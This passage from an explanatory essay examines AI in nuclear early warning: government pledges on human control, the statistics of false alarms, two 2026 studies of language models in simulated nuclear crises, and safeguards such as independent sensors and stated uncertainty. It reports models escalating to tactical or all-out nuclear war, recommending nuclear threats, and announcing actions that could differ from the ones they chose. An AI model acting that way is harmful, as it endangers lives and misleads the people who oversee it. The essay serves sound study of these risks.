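| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably, through "informing" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
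| American defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems", with people ultimately responsible | Unclear |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if these include early warning |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not explicitly |
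| Russia, report to the 2026 treaty review | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Probably, through "informing" |

Suppose an AI system combined satellite and radar data and reported 300 incoming missiles, and the president ordered retaliation without anyone examining the data. Because a person would have made the decision and crews would have turned the keys, the launch would be consistent with the statement by Biden and Xi and with the quoted American law, even if none of the missiles existed.

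The wording about "informing" decisions is much stronger, and the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026. But the governments have not defined which actions are critical or how much human involvement is enough. A watch officer who had 30 seconds to forward the computer's assessment might count as enough involvement. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" doesn't help, because it requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, which a warning system doesn't have.

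In December 2025, Congress passed another defence act, for fiscal year 2026. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reports that it has a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies, and other AI provisions throughout its 1,259 pages. The Arms Control Association's list, updated seven months later, still cites only the earlier act on human control of nuclear weapons. This suggests, but does not prove, that the new act did not extend the principle of human control to warning.

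The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems could not by themselves start a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also warns of shorter response times, intrusion and false outputs. The resolution doesn't define human control, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments.

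A committee approved the draft resolution by 115 votes to 8, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. No nuclear-armed state voted for it (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The opponents in committee included the United States, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea. France had already promised human control over "informing" decisions, so opposing the resolution did not necessarily mean opposing human control. The American delegation had objected to a separate resolution on military AI because it might lead to a global system of regulation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5.

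Governments have added little since. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls* (2026) reports that India told a UN committee in October that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement, like earlier ones, did not cover warning systems. Even a detailed treaty would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images but can't see what software a command centre runs. Lin therefore also recommends that countries impose limits on themselves.

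### The arguments for and against AI in warning

A machine-learning system could prevent some past mistakes from recurring. Soviet programmers discovered one kind of misleading reflection from clouds only after it had caused a false alarm. A system trained on years of satellite data might have already learned how sunlit clouds look in every season and from every angle. It could also continuously compare data from satellites and radars, a check American officers made by telephone in June 1980 while bomber crews waited in their aircraft. Its performance would not drop at night. If it sorted the data in seconds, the warning team could spend more of its three minutes thinking.

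Satellites detect real launches every day, so engineers can train an AI system to recognise a rocket. The harder judgement is whether a group of launches is the start of a nuclear war. Engineers have no example of a nuclear missile attack, so they would have to rely on simulations, which contain only what their designers expect an attack to look like.

Engineers would also struggle to show that the system was reliable enough. If false alarms happen at random at an average rate of *f* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*fT*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one a century, engineers would need about 300 years of operation without a false alarm. They could save time by running old sensor recordings through the system, but 30 years of recordings without a false alarm would only show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below about one a decade.

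An AI system's errors might also be harder to recognise. The random numbers of June 1980 were obviously nonsense, but a system trained to recognise attacks might turn bad data into a convincing picture of one. An enemy who understood the system could try to fool it by imitating an attack or hiding a real one. People can be deceived too, but several officers looking at different instruments are less likely to make the same mistake than several computers running the same program.

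Faster analysis may not give anyone more time. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) counts better strategic warning among the benefits of AI, but warns that faster decisions and new vulnerabilities could make inadvertent escalation more likely. If an AI system saved two minutes, a president could use them to check the warning, or planners could cut them from the schedule. Rival countries might also feel more pressure to decide faster if they believed their opponents could.

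Together, these arguments support using AI for tasks with many real examples, such as telling a rocket plume from a reflection. There is much less support for using it to judge whether several launches are an attack, and the least for letting it recommend a response.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 tested what language models choose or recommend in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the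 announcement. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to the paper's main text, the accident rule caused both of the GPT-5.2 cases, but according to some of the footnotes, the model chose all-out war.

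The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result for nuclear warning. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in its four open-ended games against other models, and it lost all four. In the eight games that had to end by a fixed turn, it always used nuclear weapons, and it won six. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have greatly overestimated its restraint. However, Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think.

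Payne's games made aggression more likely in several ways. He told the models to play national leaders, one of whom was inclined to take risks, and in some scenarios he warned them that an opportunity might not come again. Territory counted towards winning. No human players took part, so the games can't show whether people with the same instructions would have been more careful.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for advice instead. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, a model recommended that a real nuclear-armed state take one of five steps, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to the scenarios to make 9,514 questions. They asked each of eight models every question five times, shuffling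 the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers about escalation, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The models ran at a setting that allows random variation, and a stricter setting would probably have made their answers more consistent. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

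The advice also depended on the country. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the countries' policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate of these recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

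Payne counted nuclear use per game, while Jensen and colleagues counted it per answer, so their figures can differ widely without contradicting each other. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. That explains about half of Payne's 95 per cent. The rest may come from the roles he assigned, the options he offered, or how opponents provoked each other over many turns.

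Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either. They cite an earlier wargame of a US-China conflict, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The multiple-choice format also left out some sensible advice. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined or qualified the original options.

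Neither study tested whether a model could tell a false warning from a real one. They are evidence about the advice AI might give a president after an alarm, but weak evidence about how it would perform in a warning centre. They do show that anyone testing such a system should repeat each test and include deadlines.

### What would make a human check useful

Kimball proposes automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking any action that could lead to nuclear escalation, as well as regular reports and independent audits. Even with firebreaks, an AI error could mislead a president unless warning staff had the means to discover it and the president heard about it in time.

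**Independent sensors** reduce the risk that a single fault will mislead everyone. Suppose two sensors each wrongly report one harmless event in 100 as an attack. If their errors are independent and staff wait for both to agree, only one harmless event in 10,000 will cause a false alarm. But if a tenth of the first sensor's errors also affect the second, the rate rises to about one in 900. An AI program that merges data from both sensors could become a common cause of error. Staff would therefore need a way to see each sensor's data without going through the program, as some officers could in 1979 and 1980.

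This measure has the best support from real alarms, but it is expensive, and the delay could be critical. On Blair's schedule, radar confirmation begins about nine minutes after the first satellite detection. In this example, requiring both sensors to detect an attack would also miss nearly 10 per cent of attacks, compared with 5 per cent for one sensor. Commanders could limit that danger by treating disagreement between sensors as a reason to keep checking rather than as proof of a false alarm.

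**Access to raw data** lets staff check the computer's interpretation. The satellite picture was Petrov's best evidence in 1983. But access alone is not enough, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges and often ignored them. Staff would also need time to look at the data and regular practice in reading it, which becomes harder to maintain as machines take over routine work. Raw data could also mislead them. An AI system might correctly detect a launch too faint for a person to see, and an officer who saw nothing in the picture might dismiss a real attack.

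**Stated uncertainty** could stop a weak warning from looking strong. The Soviet computer rated the reliability of its false alarm as "highest". A useful confidence score has to match the system's accuracy, so that about nine in ten alarms rated 90 per cent are real. Engineers could check this for rocket launches, but not for nuclear attacks. An AI system should report its confidence that a launch has occurred separately from any judgement that the launch is part of an attack. It should also show which sensors support the warning and whether the data are unlike anything in its training data. The risk is that leaders might ignore a real attack because the system scored it at 60 per cent.

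Officers need to be able to express uncertainty too. Petrov's superiors could not tell from his report how unsure he was.

**Practice with wrong machine advice** is meant to reduce automation bias. Students in Skitka's experiment obeyed fewer false instructions after learning about such errors, but nobody has published a similar test with nuclear warning staff. The drills would have to include simulated attacks that the computer missed or rated as doubtful, because staff who practised only with false alarms might learn to dismiss every warning. The drills would also need separate equipment and clear announcements to avoid repeating the mistakes of November 1979 and Hawaii.

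**More time to decide** would make most of the other measures more useful. Warning staff can't create that time, because it depends on how soon leaders are prepared to launch. Kimball argues that nuclear-armed states should give up plans for prompt retaliation. A president who was prepared to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating could compare sensor readings, hear doubts and find out whether the missiles were real. Waiting would also make it less disastrous for an officer to dismiss a real attack, because submarines at sea could still retaliate.

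Under a policy of waiting, an attack might destroy many of the Minuteman missiles in their silos, and it might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could send an order. An enemy might also be more tempted to strike first if it thought such an attack would work. The policy therefore needs submarines, communications and a line of succession that can survive an attack. A country without these could not safely adopt it just by changing its instructions to staff.

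**Authority to report doubt** matters because a warning can reach commanders before any objection to it, as Petrov's alarm did, and because a commander may not act on an objection, as happened on the *Vincennes*. Warning staff should be able to attach a doubt to an alarm, with a reason, and the officer who briefs the president should have to pass it on. Staff should not be able to delete the alarm. A mistaken or disloyal officer could then delay a response to a real attack but not hide the attack. The main drawback would be a more complicated briefing, which is serious because Blair's schedule allows only about a minute for it.

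**Protection from punishment** would make it easier for officers to use that authority. Those who remember Petrov's reprimand, or who fear small errors as the Malmstrom crews did, may otherwise keep quiet. Aviation offers a possible model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintended violations that they report promptly. The number of accidents this has prevented is hard to establish, and a nuclear version would have to keep the reports secret.

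Protection should cover honest mistakes in both directions, but not drug use, sabotage or deliberately ignoring procedure. If an officer could lose a career for confirming a false alarm but not for doubting a real attack, dismissing alarms would be safer for the officer even though it might be more dangerous for the country.

**Rest** addresses slow reactions and missed signals. There is strong evidence that tired people perform worse, although nobody has publicly measured how much rest warning staff need. Rest should reduce both kinds of error, since it doesn't make people more inclined to believe or doubt an alarm. AI could help by taking over repetitive searches, but a person who only watches a reliable machine may become less attentive. More rest also requires more staff. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or 3.5 people working 48 hours each. Cutting their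 week to 36 hours would raise that to about 4.7 people, before allowing for training, illness and leave.
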